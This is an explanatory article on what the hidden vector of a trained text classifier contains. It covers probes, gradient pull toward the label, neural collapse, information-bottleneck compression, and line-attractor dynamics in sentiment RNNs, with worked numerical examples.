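# What task-trained text representations contain, and how probes test it

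## What is the vector before the classifier head?

Text classification means giving a piece of text one label from a fixed set. Examples include filtering spam and identifying the language of a page. In sentiment analysis, the label is whether the writer feels positive or negative about something, such as a film or a product. Most modern text classifiers are neural networks with two parts. The encoder, by far the larger part, turns the text into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The classifier head, usually a single layer, turns the hidden vector into one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the prediction.

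The head receives only the hidden vector, so any information about the text that affects the predicted label must be in that vector. BERT, an encoder that Google researchers introduced in 2018, produces 768 numbers per text in its smaller version, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them. People do know the network's training label, which is the label it learned to predict, but knowing that a classifier was trained on sentiment doesn't show that its vector contains only information about sentiment.

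Four short reviews make the issue concrete:

- "The ramen was wonderful"
- "The ramen was awful"
- "The pizza was wonderful"
- "The pizza was awful"

Someone could label restaurant reviews by sentiment, which groups the positive reviews together, or by dish, which groups the ramen reviews together. Predicting one label doesn't seem to require information about the other, so a network trained on sentiment might not distinguish ramen from pizza.

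### From a sentence to a label

A tokenizer first cuts a text such as "The ramen was wonderful" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so its tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces. *Masked Language Models* (2026), a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing, gives the example of the place name "Sanitas", which becomes "San" plus "itas". The network then looks up a vector for each token, called a word embedding, in a table. At this stage, "ramen" has the same embedding whether the sentence calls it wonderful or terrible.

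The encoder mixes these token vectors, producing a new vector for each token that also depends on the surrounding words. Texts vary in length, but the head takes an input of fixed size, so the network reduces the token vectors to one by pooling. It can average them, take the largest value in each dimension, or keep only one token's vector. We call the resulting vector h.

The head computes the scores

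z = Wh + b

where W is a grid of weights with one row per label and one column per entry of h, and b adds a constant to each label's score. Every score is therefore a weighted sum of the entries of h. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, suggest thinking of each row of W as a prototype of its class: the more h resembles the row, the higher the score.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that h had only two entries. Suppose also that the row of W for "positive" is (1, 0), the row for "negative" is (−1, 0), and b is zero. An encoder might place the four reviews like this:

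| Review | h | Positive score | Negative score | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ramen was wonderful | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0.88 |
| The ramen was awful | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0.12 |
| The pizza was wonderful | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0.88 |
| The pizza was awful | (−1, −1) | −1 | 1 | 0.12 |

The last column comes from the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of label k is exp(zₖ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all labels j. For the first review that is e¹ / (e¹ + e⁻¹), or 0.88.

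Training usually measures the network's error with the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. For the first review, the loss is −log 0.88, about 0.13, if the correct label is "positive", and −log 0.12, about 2.1, if it is "negative". Training changes the weights in small steps that lower the average loss over many labelled texts, and in most set-ups it changes the encoder's weights along with the head's.

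Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so with two labels only the difference between the scores matters. That difference depends on h along a single direction, the one in which the two rows of W differ. In the table, this direction is the first entry. In BERT's 768-number vector, h could move along 767 other directions without changing the predicted probability, so the vector has room for far more than the one number a sentiment head uses.

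### Where different networks take the vector

The formula for the head hardly changes from one kind of network to another. What changes is the place where h comes from.

A recurrent network processes the text one token at a time, combining the current token's embedding with its own previous state to get a new state. The state after the last token is usually used as h. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, describe it as a compressed representation of the whole text, but note that it reflects the end of a sentence more than the beginning. One remedy is to run a second network from right to left and join the two final states. Another is to average the states over all tokens. In the four reviews, the dish comes second and the sentiment word comes last, so the last state might reflect the sentiment more than the dish, whichever label the network was trained on.

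Convolutional networks work with short windows of neighbouring words. In the classifier of *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014), each filter computes one number for every window in the sentence, and the network keeps only each filter's largest number. These maxima make up h, which therefore does not record where in the sentence they occurred.

BERT is a transformer, a network in which every layer updates each token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. This mechanism is called attention. In BERT it runs in both directions, so each token can draw on the entire text. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) adds a special classification token, CLS, which stands for no word, to the front of every input. The classifier head uses only h, the CLS token's vector in the final layer.

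*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast classifiers, cites work by Behrendt and colleagues for the view that the CLS token is a suboptimal bottleneck, because its final vector lacks useful context held in other tokens and earlier layers. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) starts from the similar premise that the vectors of ordinary tokens also capture information about the whole sentence, so a classifier may do better by using them too. Failing to find the dish in the CLS vector therefore doesn't show that the network has lost it, since the word "ramen" has its own vector a few positions along, which may hold that information.

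Large language models of the GPT and Llama families are decoder-only transformers trained to predict the next token. Their attention runs one way, so each token's vector can draw only on that token and earlier ones. A marker at the front would be useless because it could draw only on itself. Only the last token can draw on the full text, so the clinical-text classifier in *Selective Fine-Tuning of GPT Architectures for Parameter-Efficient Clinical Text Classification* (2026) and the Llama 3 classifier in *Dual-Tuned Experts* (2026) both use its vector. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) first appends an end-of-text marker if there isn't one already, and uses the marker's vector as h. Without a marker, h for the first review would be the vector for the word "wonderful".

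### What the vector holds before training on the label begins

"Trained on sentiment" covers two quite different histories.

A network trained from scratch starts with small random weights. If its only loss is the classification loss, every change to those weights comes from the labels. Jurafsky and Martin describe recurrent classifiers this way. The individual words have no loss of their own, and only the error on the final label drives the weight changes throughout the network. This is the kind of network whose hidden vector one would most expect to reflect only its training task.

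Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia before giving it any sentiment labels. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of these, and trained the network to predict the originals from the context. To fill the gap in "The ramen was served in a hot ___", a network needs information about the topic and the grammar of the sentence. When sentiment training begins, BERT's vectors therefore already contain a lot of information that was learned for a different task.

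It is less clear what the CLS vector contains at this point. During pretraining it had its own task, predicting whether the second of two text segments really followed the first. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that, for this reason, the vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without further training. Jurafsky and Martin write that it will tend to contain information about the whole sequence. Both can be right, because the task requires information about the segments' content but doesn't train the vectors of similar sentences to be close together.

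Fine-tuning trains such a network further on a narrower task. For a two-label sentiment task, Devlin and colleagues add a head with 2 × 768 = 1,536 new weights to the smaller BERT, which already has roughly 110 million. They train all of these weights, but for only three passes over the labelled data. Jurafsky and Martin note that updating only the last few layers is often enough for reasonable performance. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* keeps the original weights fixed and trains only the head and some small added matrices called adapters.

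At the extreme, an engineer can freeze the whole encoder and train only the head, as in the first of two training stages in *Dual-Tuned Experts*. The hidden vectors are then the same whether the head learns sentiment or dish. The claim that the vector reflects only its training task is false for such a classifier, because the labels had no effect on the vector. The claim is more interesting when training also changes the encoder. The question is then how much of the earlier content survives fine-tuning or, if the encoder was trained from scratch, why it would contain any unrelated content at all.

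### Three meanings of "encoded"

The standard tool for examining hidden vectors is the probe, a separate and usually small classifier. A researcher freezes the vectors and trains the probe on them to predict a property of the text other than the training label, such as the dish. If the probe predicts well on new texts, the vectors carry information about that property in a form the probe can use. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a probe that predicts parts of speech from the vectors of a network trained on sentiment.

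People who use probes often say that a vector "encodes" a property, and the word hides three different claims.

A property is *present* if some method could, in principle, recover it from the vector. In information theory terms, the property and the vector have mutual information above zero, meaning that knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the property. This is a very weak condition. If the head gets the sentiment of all four reviews right, the dish is absent only when the two wonderful reviews have identical vectors and the two awful ones do too. If changing "ramen" to "pizza" changes the vector even in the ninth decimal place, the dish is present.

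It is *extractable* if a simple probe can recover it. In the table above, the second entry of h is 1 for ramen and −1 for pizza, so a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the entries and checks it against a threshold, gets all four dishes right. Now rearrange the vectors:

- "The ramen was wonderful": (1, 1)
- "The ramen was awful": (−1, −1)
- "The pizza was wonderful": (1, −1)
- "The pizza was awful": (−1, 1)

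The first entry still gives the sentiment, so the same head still works. The vector also still encodes the dish, because the entries have the same sign for ramen and opposite signs for pizza. But no weighted sum of the entries separates the two dishes, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four cases right. A probe that multiplies the entries gets all four. Whether a property counts as extractable therefore depends on which probes are allowed.

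A property is *used* if the network relies on it for its output. In the original table, the head multiplies the second entry by zero. Changing that entry from 1 to −1 turns the ramen review's vector into the pizza review's and leaves the probability of "positive" at 0.88. The dish is extractable from h, but the head does not use it. A good probe score cannot show whether the network uses a property because, as Belinkov stresses, researchers train the probe separately from the network. The encoder may still use the dish even though the head does not. "Cold" is a complaint about ramen but often praise for beer, so an encoder may need to combine the dish with the adjective to get the sentiment right.

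Evidence supports the claim under test, that the hidden vector reflects only the task the network was trained on. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks to sort texts into three classes. On artificial texts, more than 97% of the variation in the hidden states lay in two dimensions, and the states filled a triangle with one corner per class. The pattern was similar but less regular in networks trained on real news articles. A state's position in the triangle tracked the relative evidence for each class, which is what the head needs to choose a class.

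The remaining 3% of the variation could still be enough for a probe to detect a property, because the probe needs only a consistent difference, which may be small. If the claim is about what information is present, it fails as soon as ramen and pizza reviews get even slightly different vectors, so hardly any real network could satisfy it. If it is about what can be extracted, experiments can settle it by testing whether a simple probe can still tell ramen reviews from pizza reviews after the network is trained on sentiment alone.

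## Why does training pull that vector towards the label?

If training could change the hidden vector h directly, each step would move h against the gradient of the loss with respect to h. For each entry of h, this gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that entry grows. The gradient therefore determines which information in h the label can affect.

### The gradient for a single text

Let c be the correct label. The loss is −log p_c, where p_c is the predicted probability of that label, and putting in the softmax formula gives

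L = −z_c + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

When the score zₖ rises, the second term rises at the rate exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is pₖ. The first term falls at the rate 1 if k is the correct label and otherwise doesn't change. The gradient with respect to the scores is therefore p − y, where p lists the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct label and a 0 for every other label. *Generalized Data Weighting via Class-level Gradient Manipulation* (2021) arrives at the same formula. Since z = Wh + b, the chain rule gives

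∂L/∂h = Wᵀ(p − y)

This is a sum of the head's rows, each multiplied by its label's entry in p − y. *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a pull and a push. A training step pulls h towards the row of the correct label with strength 1 − p_c, and pushes it away from every other row k with strength pₖ.

The entries of p add up to 1, and so do those of y, so the same gradient can also take the form

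∂L/∂h = Σ pₖ(wₖ − w_c), summed over every label k except c

where wₖ is the row of W for label k. Every gradient is thus a combination of differences between rows, and K labels give at most K − 1 independent differences. In BERT's 768-number vector, a two-label sentiment head can push h only back and forth along one line. A head for five star ratings can push it in at most four independent directions.

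Take a positive review of a ramen restaurant with h = (0.2, 1.5, −0.7). The first entry stands for sentiment, the second for the dish and the third for something else, such as the length of the review. The head's rows are (1, 0, 0) for "positive" and (−1, 0, 0) for "negative", and b is zero. The scores are 0.2 and −0.2, which gives "positive" a probability of 0.599. So p − y is (−0.401, 0.401), and the gradient is

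−0.401 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.401 × (−1, 0, 0) = (−0.80, 0, 0)

A step of size 1 subtracts this from h. The sentiment entry rises from 0.2 to about 1.0, the probability of "positive" rises to 0.88, and the other two entries stay where they were. The same vector under a head for dishes behaves like this:

| | Sentiment head | Dish head |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of W | (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0) |
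| Correct label | positive | ramen |
| Its probability before the step | 0.599 | 0.953 |
| Gradient | (−0.80, 0, 0) | (0, −0.09, 0) |
| h after the step | (1.00, 1.5, −0.7) | (0.2, 1.59, −0.7) |

The dish step is small because the head already gave "ramen" a high probability. In sentiment training, the gradient makes the vector reflect the label, but it neither strengthens nor weakens the dish entry.

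Training also changes the head. Yang and colleagues show that each row moves towards the vectors of its own class and away from those of the others. In the example, the row for "positive" moves by 0.401 × h and becomes (1.08, 0.60, −0.28), so it now gives some weight to the dish. A positive pizza review with −1.5 in the dish entry would pull the dish weight back by a similar amount. If the training set has as many positive reviews of pizza as of ramen, these pulls roughly cancel. If most ramen reviews are positive and most pizza reviews negative, the pulls add up, and the sentiment head learns to use the dish.

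### Shared weights

No real training step changes h directly. As Yang and colleagues note, the encoder learns only through the product of two things: the gradient with respect to h, and the Jacobian J, a table of how much each entry of h changes when each encoder weight changes. If g is the gradient with respect to h, a small step of size η on the encoder's weights changes h by approximately

−η J Jᵀ g

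The matrix J Jᵀ describes how the entries of h change together because they share weights. Suppose it has ones on the diagonal and 0.3 in the two places that link sentiment to dish. The gradient (−0.80, 0, 0) then raises the sentiment entry by 0.80 and the dish entry by 0.24, from 1.5 to 1.74, even though the sentiment head gives the dish entry no weight.

The same step also changes the vectors of all other texts, because they pass through the same encoder. A correction for one ramen review may shift the vector of every text that contains "ramen" or "wonderful". Over thousands of texts, these side effects may partly cancel or accumulate, and we can't tell which from the gradient formula. They could weaken the dish entry as easily as strengthen it. The rule that h moves only along differences between the head's rows would therefore be exact if training could adjust h freely, but it is only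 a tendency when an encoder computes h.

### What could remove the other directions

Most training set-ups include weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights that shrinks them slightly at every step. If weight decay acted on h itself and shrank each entry by 1% per step, the loss would keep rebuilding the sentiment entry. Nothing would rebuild the dish entry, so it would fall from 1.5 to 0.55 after 100 steps and to 0.01 after 500. Even then, a linear probe might recover the dish if that entry varied little for other reasons.

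In a real network, the penalty acts on the weights. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) shows how this penalty can still shrink the unused directions of h. The paper studies networks that end in at least two linear layers, so one linear layer produces h and the head takes h as input. Weight decay balances these two layers, so for each entry of h, the squared weights that produce the entry come to have the same sum as the squared weights that the head applies to it. If the sentiment head gives the dish entry zero weight, the weights that produce the dish entry must shrink to zero too.

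The vector h in a BERT classifier has 768 entries, so a lack of room does not explain why training pulls it towards the label. If h had only one or two entries, the encoder would have little room for anything besides sentiment. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, found that image classifiers kept their accuracy when the vector had only as many entries as there were classes. A two-label sentiment classifier could probably work with a very short vector too.

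Weight decay also takes time, and cross-entropy keeps training the network during that time. The probability of the correct label never quite reaches 1, so the pull towards the label weakens but never stops, even when the network labels every training text correctly. If training continues long after that point, the effect can be more drastic than a shrinking dish entry.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers with three kinds of architecture on seven datasets. They continued for 300 to 350 passes over the data, well beyond the point where the networks made almost no errors on the training images. All classes had the same number of images, and training used weight decay. The hidden vectors moved towards a very regular arrangement, which they named neural collapse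 and described by four properties:

- Variation within each class vanishes. If μ_c is the average vector of class c, the within-class covariance, which averages (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over the training examples, goes to zero.
- The class averages, measured from the average of all classes, become equally long and spread out as far as possible. The cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(K − 1).
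- Each row of W lines up with the average vector of its class.
- The network's prediction becomes the class whose average vector is nearest to h.

With two labels the cosine is −1, so the class averages are on opposite sides of the centre. With three labels it is −1/2, so they form an equilateral triangle, much like the one Aitken and colleagues found in recurrent text classifiers.

The loss of variation within classes matters most for what the vector contains. At exact collapse, "The ramen was wonderful" and "The pizza was wonderful" have the same vector, so no probe can tell them apart. If, say, 70% of the positive reviews were about ramen, a probe could still beat chance on the dish, but only by guessing it from the sentiment. At exact collapse, the claim that the vector reflects only its training task would be literally true on the training data.

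*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) illustrates the loss with a thought experiment. Ten kinds of pictures are sorted into two groups of five, such as animals and objects, and a network is trained to predict only the group. If the network collapses completely on new pictures as well, it maps every picture to one of two points. A classifier that uses those vectors can then correctly identify at most two of the ten kinds, or 20%, because it can name only one kind for each point.

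### Why collapse is the minimum in a simplified model

Much of the theory uses what researchers call the unconstrained features model. It leaves out the encoder and treats the vector of each training example as a set of numbers that training can choose freely. Zhu and colleagues minimise

average cross-entropy + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²

where H contains all the hidden vectors, the double bars measure size, and the λs set the strength of each penalty. They prove that if the classes are balanced and h has at least as many entries as there are labels, every global minimum is a collapsed arrangement. If h has more entries than there are labels, the problem also has no other local minimum in which training could get stuck.

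Variation within a class vanishes in this model because training solves the same problem for every review in the class. With the head fixed, training must find, for each positive review, the h that minimizes the loss for "positive" plus the penalty on h. The penalty makes this function strictly convex, or bowl-shaped, so exactly one h minimizes it, and all positive reviews get that same vector.

The argument relies on a model that leaves out the words of the review. A real encoder computes h from those words, and giving two different reviews identical vectors may be much harder than giving them similar ones. Jacot and colleagues make this objection, calling the model data-agnostic. Zhu and colleagues defend the model on the grounds that modern networks are flexible enough to produce almost any vectors for their training data. In support, they trained networks on images with random labels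 and still found collapse, although the images in each class had nothing in common.

Jacot and colleagues partly close the gap by proving that variation within classes vanishes in complete networks trained by gradient descent with weight decay. Their proof requires squared loss instead of cross-entropy, a first layer at least as wide as the number of training examples, smooth activation functions and the final linear layers described above. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the result about the minimum to transformers.

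The minimum of the loss matters little if training stops well short of it. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) points out that standard training does not enforce collapse in practice, even though collapse characterizes the minimum of balanced cross-entropy. Zhu and colleagues found that three different optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes, all led to collapse on two image datasets. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026), however, argues that the choice of optimizer does matter.

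Unequal class sizes can also change the result. A rare label's row gets few pulls from its own texts and many pushes from the others. Yang and colleagues explain that, under extreme imbalance, the pushes dominate and the rows of several rare labels can merge. If almost all the reviews in a training set have five stars, the network might fail to keep two-star and three-star reviews apart. The vector would then contain even less information than the training label. Yang and colleagues avoid this by fixing the head's rows at equal angles from the start and training only the encoder.

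### New data

Researchers usually test probes on texts that the network didn't see in training, so it matters whether collapse extends to them. Hui and colleagues trained image classifiers until the training loss was close to zero, then compared the variation within classes on training and test images. The variation often fell to almost nothing on the training images, but it never became negligible on the test images for any combination of dataset and architecture they tested. They conclude that collapse is mainly a feature of how networks fit their training examples.

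This doesn't mean that the test vectors record everything in the picture. In a further experiment, Hui and colleagues first trained networks on two broad groups, such as animals and objects, and then fine-tuned them to distinguish the kinds within each group. Networks that had collapsed further on the first task did worse on the second. That fits the idea that collapse discards information the first label didn't require, but fine-tuning changes the whole network, so the result can't show exactly what the earlier vector contained. In a small network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, they also found that earlier layers collapsed later and less strongly than the last hidden layer.

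### Language models and text classifiers

A language model that predicts the next token is also a classifier, with one label for each token in its vocabulary. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions under which researchers normally expect collapse and point out that language modelling breaks all of them. Fine-tuning on two-label sentiment comes closer:

| Condition | Wu and Papyan's language models | Two-label sentiment with BERT |
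|---|---|---|
| No more labels than entries of h, plus one | 29,233 labels, at most 1,024 entries | 2 labels, 768 entries |
| Equally common labels | about 16,000 examples per token on average, with a standard deviation above 32,000 | often true of standard datasets |
| The same input always has the same label | a comma follows "Once upon a time" only three quarters of the time | mostly true, except for mixed reviews |
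| Training well past zero error | 1 to 10 passes over the data | 3 passes in the original BERT experiments |

Wu and Papyan trained 230 small language models on simple children's stories. Variation among the vectors that precede the same token fell as the models became wider and trained for longer, and stronger weight decay reduced it further. The rows of the head did not become aligned with the class averages. In language data, some of the four properties can evidently emerge without the others. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness*, where they compared BERT with three versions that other researchers had trained to reduce gender bias. For gender-related words, all three versions had more consistent alignment between head and class averages, but were less accurate when the nearest class average was used to predict the token.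 The other two measures moved towards collapse in one version and away from it in two.

Much longer training brings language models closer to collapse. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) trained small transformers for 10,000 passes over next-token tasks, and variation within classes fell as training went on. Large language models are trained for only a few passes over their data.

Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, measured the variation among vectors in a layer near the output of 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. In 13 of them, 79% to 91% of that variation was among vectors that preceded the same next token, and in the other it was 69%. In a fully collapsed model it would be 0%. The share showed no consistent trend with size, although the largest model had about 100 times as many weights as the smallest.

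Abrahao argues that this variation is stored information about the context and not a sign of unfinished collapse. If the context helps to decide which token in a group of similar tokens comes next, the vectors for that group can't all be identical, because the head would then have no basis for the choice. For groups of two tokens, Abrahao proves a minimum amount of variation that grows with the information the context gives about the choice. In the measurements, though, only the differences between the average vectors of tokens in the same group followed that information. These differences make up 4% to 13% of the total variation, and the total showed no such relation. The evidence that the rest of the variation is stored context is therefore weaker than the evidence for the minimum.

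In a sentiment classifier, this minimum doesn't include which dish a review is about. A two-label head only has to separate positive reviews from negative ones, so it doesn't need the vectors for positive reviews to differ from each other. Any reason the model had during pretraining to distinguish ramen from pizza disappears when sentiment becomes the only loss.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT to recognise toxic online comments and, separately, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They measured the variation within classes relative to the distance between classes. This ratio fell during the first few passes through the training data and then stayed roughly level, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The ratios for training texts and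 held-out texts were within a factor of ten of each other.

That is weaker evidence against collapse in text classifiers than it looks, because the vectors they measured had 168,960 entries for the comments and 98,304 for the sentence pairs. These numbers are exactly 220 × 768 and 128 × 768, which suggests that Hill and colleagues joined the vectors of all token positions into one. The usual BERT head reads only the CLS vector, so the loss has zero gradient with respect to every other token's vector in the final layer, and one wouldn't expect those vectors to collapse. The CLS vector could have collapsed almost completely without changing the overall figure much. This evidence doesn't settle whether it does in ordinary fine-tuning, though exact collapse is unlikely after three passes over the data.

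### Training as compression

Neural collapse describes where the vectors end up in space. An older account describes the same tendency in terms of information. Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 that a deep network learns to keep what its input X reveals about the label Y and to discard the rest. Their idea builds on the information bottleneck, a method that looks for a representation T that minimises

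I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

Here I stands for mutual information, and β sets the weight on information about the label relative to the penalty for storing information about the input. For a sentiment classifier, the ideal T would keep the sentiment and discard the dish. Zhu and colleagues note that neural collapse fits this account. With two equally common labels, a fully collapsed vector carries exactly one bit about the text, which is the label.

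Experiments by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby in 2017 seemed to show such compression. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) recounts that they tracked small networks whose units used the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Information about the input first rose, then fell during a second, longer phase of training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this compression phase explains why deep networks do well on new data. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) calls the result surprising because the loss contains no term that rewards compression.

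Saxe and colleagues replied in 2018 that the second phase, compression, came from the tanh function. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes their comparison of the same networks with tanh and with ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The compression phase appeared with tanh, but when they used ReLU, information about the input kept rising in all the ReLU layers. If compression depends on the choice of function, it can't be inherent to how networks learn.

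The method of measurement helps to explain the difference. *Information Bottleneck* (2021), which analyses quantized networks, notes that for continuous inputs the mutual information between the input and a hidden layer is infinite with any of the standard activation functions. Researchers therefore often sort the layer's outputs into bins and measure the information in the binned values. Suppose two texts give a tanh unit the inputs 0.5 and 1. Its outputs are 0.46 and 0.76, which fall into different bins. If training makes the weights ten times larger, the inputs become 5 and 10, and both outputs are above 0.999. The measured information falls because the outputs now share a bin, even though they still differ. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so the same change in weights would move them further apart.

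Later work has not fully supported either side. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports compression using a different way of estimating the information. *Information Bottleneck* calculates the information exactly by studying networks whose units can take only a limited number of values. Compression occurred only in the last hidden layer with tanh, and in no hidden layer with ReLU. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Gabrié and colleagues found in 2019 that ReLU networks can compress if the input contains both relevant and irrelevant information for the task. Restaurant reviews contain both when the task is to predict sentiment.

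Even a reliable measurement of compression would be weak evidence about whether the vector keeps any particular property of the text, because I(X; T) measures only the total information the vector carries about the text. If it fell from twelve bits to six, the one bit needed to tell ramen from pizza could be among the six lost or the six that remained.

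## How does a vector trained on sentiment differ from one trained on topic, stars or emotion?

To see which information a training label brings out, researchers can compare the positions of word and text vectors before and after training, and then compare networks trained on different labels. The label affects even the word embeddings, the vectors that enter the network.

### "Good" and "bad" before and after sentiment training

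In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, Yoon Kim gave one classifier two copies of the same word2vec embeddings. Word2vec had learned a 300-number vector for each word from the words around it in 100 billion words of news. Kim kept one copy fixed and updated the other while training the classifier on positive and negative film reviews. The table shows the four nearest neighbours of five tokens in each copy, measured by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors.

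| Token | Nearest in the fixed copy | Nearest in the trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| bad | good, terrible, horrible, lousy | terrible, horrible, lousy, stupid |
| good | great, bad, terrific, decent | nice, decent, solid, terrific |
| n't | os, ca, ireland, wo | not, never, nothing, neither |
| ! | 2,500, entire, jez, changer | 2,500, lush, beautiful, terrific |
| , | decasia, abysmally, demise, valiant | but, dragon, a, and |

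The nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good" before training, but "good" was not among the nearest four afterwards. The exclamation mark had no word2vec vector, so it started with a random one, and its neighbours in the fixed copy are accidental. Training moved it close to "lush", "beautiful" and "terrific", because enthusiastic reviewers use it.

"Great" also dropped out of the neighbours of "good", while "nice" and "solid" moved in. Kim remarks that "good" is arguably closer to "nice" than to "great" for expressing sentiment. The network was trained on only two labels, but it seems to have separated words by strength as well. This makes sense because a stronger positive word should raise the probability of "positive" more than a weaker one.

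Word2vec gives opposites similar vectors because people use them in similar contexts. Both "good" and "bad" fit into "The ramen was ___". *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) cites "east" and "west", and "expensive" and "inexpensive", as pairs that appear in nearly identical contexts. *Computing Lexical Contrast* (2013) compared strongly contrasting pairs, synonyms and random pairs, and found that both contrasting words and synonyms tended to occur in similar contexts. A method that learns only from context therefore has trouble telling opposites from synonyms.

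Context still provides some information about the difference between a word and its opposite. *Computing Lexical Contrast* also describes an experiment in which people read sentences with an adjective removed. Most of them did not confuse the missing word with its opposite, so the contexts must have contained some clue. Kim's results also support this. On the two-label film reviews, the classifier reached 86.8% accuracy with fixed embeddings and 87.2% when it trained them. "Good" and "bad" were close neighbours in the fixed embeddings, but the vectors still differed enough for later layers to separate positive from negative reviews.

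Training a network to recognise the dish would not favour moving "good" away from "bad" if both words were equally common in reviews of ramen and pizza. Kim also trained classifiers on question types, but published these neighbours only for sentiment. Studies of recurrent networks compare labels more directly.

### Positive or negative: a line

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained four kinds of recurrent network on three sets of reviews labelled positive or negative. In these networks, the state after each token is

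hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where xₜ is the token's embedding.

Researchers collected the states a network passed through while processing 1,000 test reviews. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. In a network trained on Yelp reviews, two or three of these directions accounted for about 90% of the variance. In the same kind of network before training, the variance was spread over many more directions.

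Next they searched for fixed points, which are states that hardly change when the input is zero:

F(h*, 0) ≈ h*

A state at a fixed point stays there until a word moves it. The search found about 500 fixed points along a curve that ran in the same direction as the head's weights. Maheswaranathan and colleagues call this a line attractor because the fixed points form a line and nearby states drift towards it.

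When a review begins "The ramen was great", the state starts near the middle of the line and barely moves during the first three words. "Great" pushes it towards the positive end, and it stays there while neutral words follow. If the review later describes the service as "awful", that word pushes the state back. The final position roughly equals the number of positive words minus the number of negative ones, with stronger words counting for more. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that nearly all of these networks mainly count positive and negative words.

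Counting over a whole review requires a long memory. Close to a fixed point, each token multiplies a small displacement of the state by a number λ, which depends on the direction of the displacement. After t tokens, the share that remains is

λᵗ = e^(−t/τ), where τ = 1/|ln λ| for λ between 0 and 1

The time constant τ is thus the number of tokens after which about 37% of a push remains. Along the line it was about 1,000 tokens, and the average Yelp review had about 175 words, so a push from the first word would keep 84% of its size until the end. In the two next slowest directions, with time constants of about 100 tokens, it would keep 17%. In a direction with a time constant of 10 tokens, less than a ten-millionth would remain.

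Forgetting, like weight decay, could therefore remove the dish from the hidden vector. Suppose "ramen" is the second word of a 175-word review and changes the state only in directions with a time constant of 10 tokens. Almost none of that change would remain in the final vector. In "The ramen was wonderful", only two tokens follow "ramen", so 82% of the change would remain. A probe for the dish might then succeed on short reviews and fail on long ones, even with the same network.

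Counting words accounts for most of these networks' accuracy. On Yelp, a simple classifier that ignores word order reached 93.4%, against 95.8% for the best recurrent network. On IMDB film reviews, it slightly outperformed all four recurrent networks. But counting can't explain the recurrent network's higher accuracy on Yelp, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that the networks could also process phrases such as "not bad".

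### What happens at "not good"

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, looked for that mechanism in their best Yelp network. Shuffling the words of the test reviews lowered accuracy by about 4%, so the network used word order.

They found that words such as "not" and "extremely" push the state off the line, which changes the effect of the words that follow. After "not", the word "good" pushes the state towards the negative end, and after "extremely" it pushes the state harder towards the positive end. This change fades as the state returns to the line over the next 5 to 10 tokens.

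Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance in these sideways movements. In the plane they define, "not" and "never" fell on one side and "extremely" and "very" on the other. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed this plane from the state at every token, the network stopped processing phrases with these modifiers correctly but still added up positive and negative words. They also built a word-counting model in which the influence of modifiers fades after a few words, and it recovered about 90% of the recurrent network's advantage over plain counting.

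The top two principal components of the states did not contain the plane. An analysis of only those two components would have found the line but missed how the network handles negation. A direction's share of the variance therefore doesn't show how much the network relies on it.

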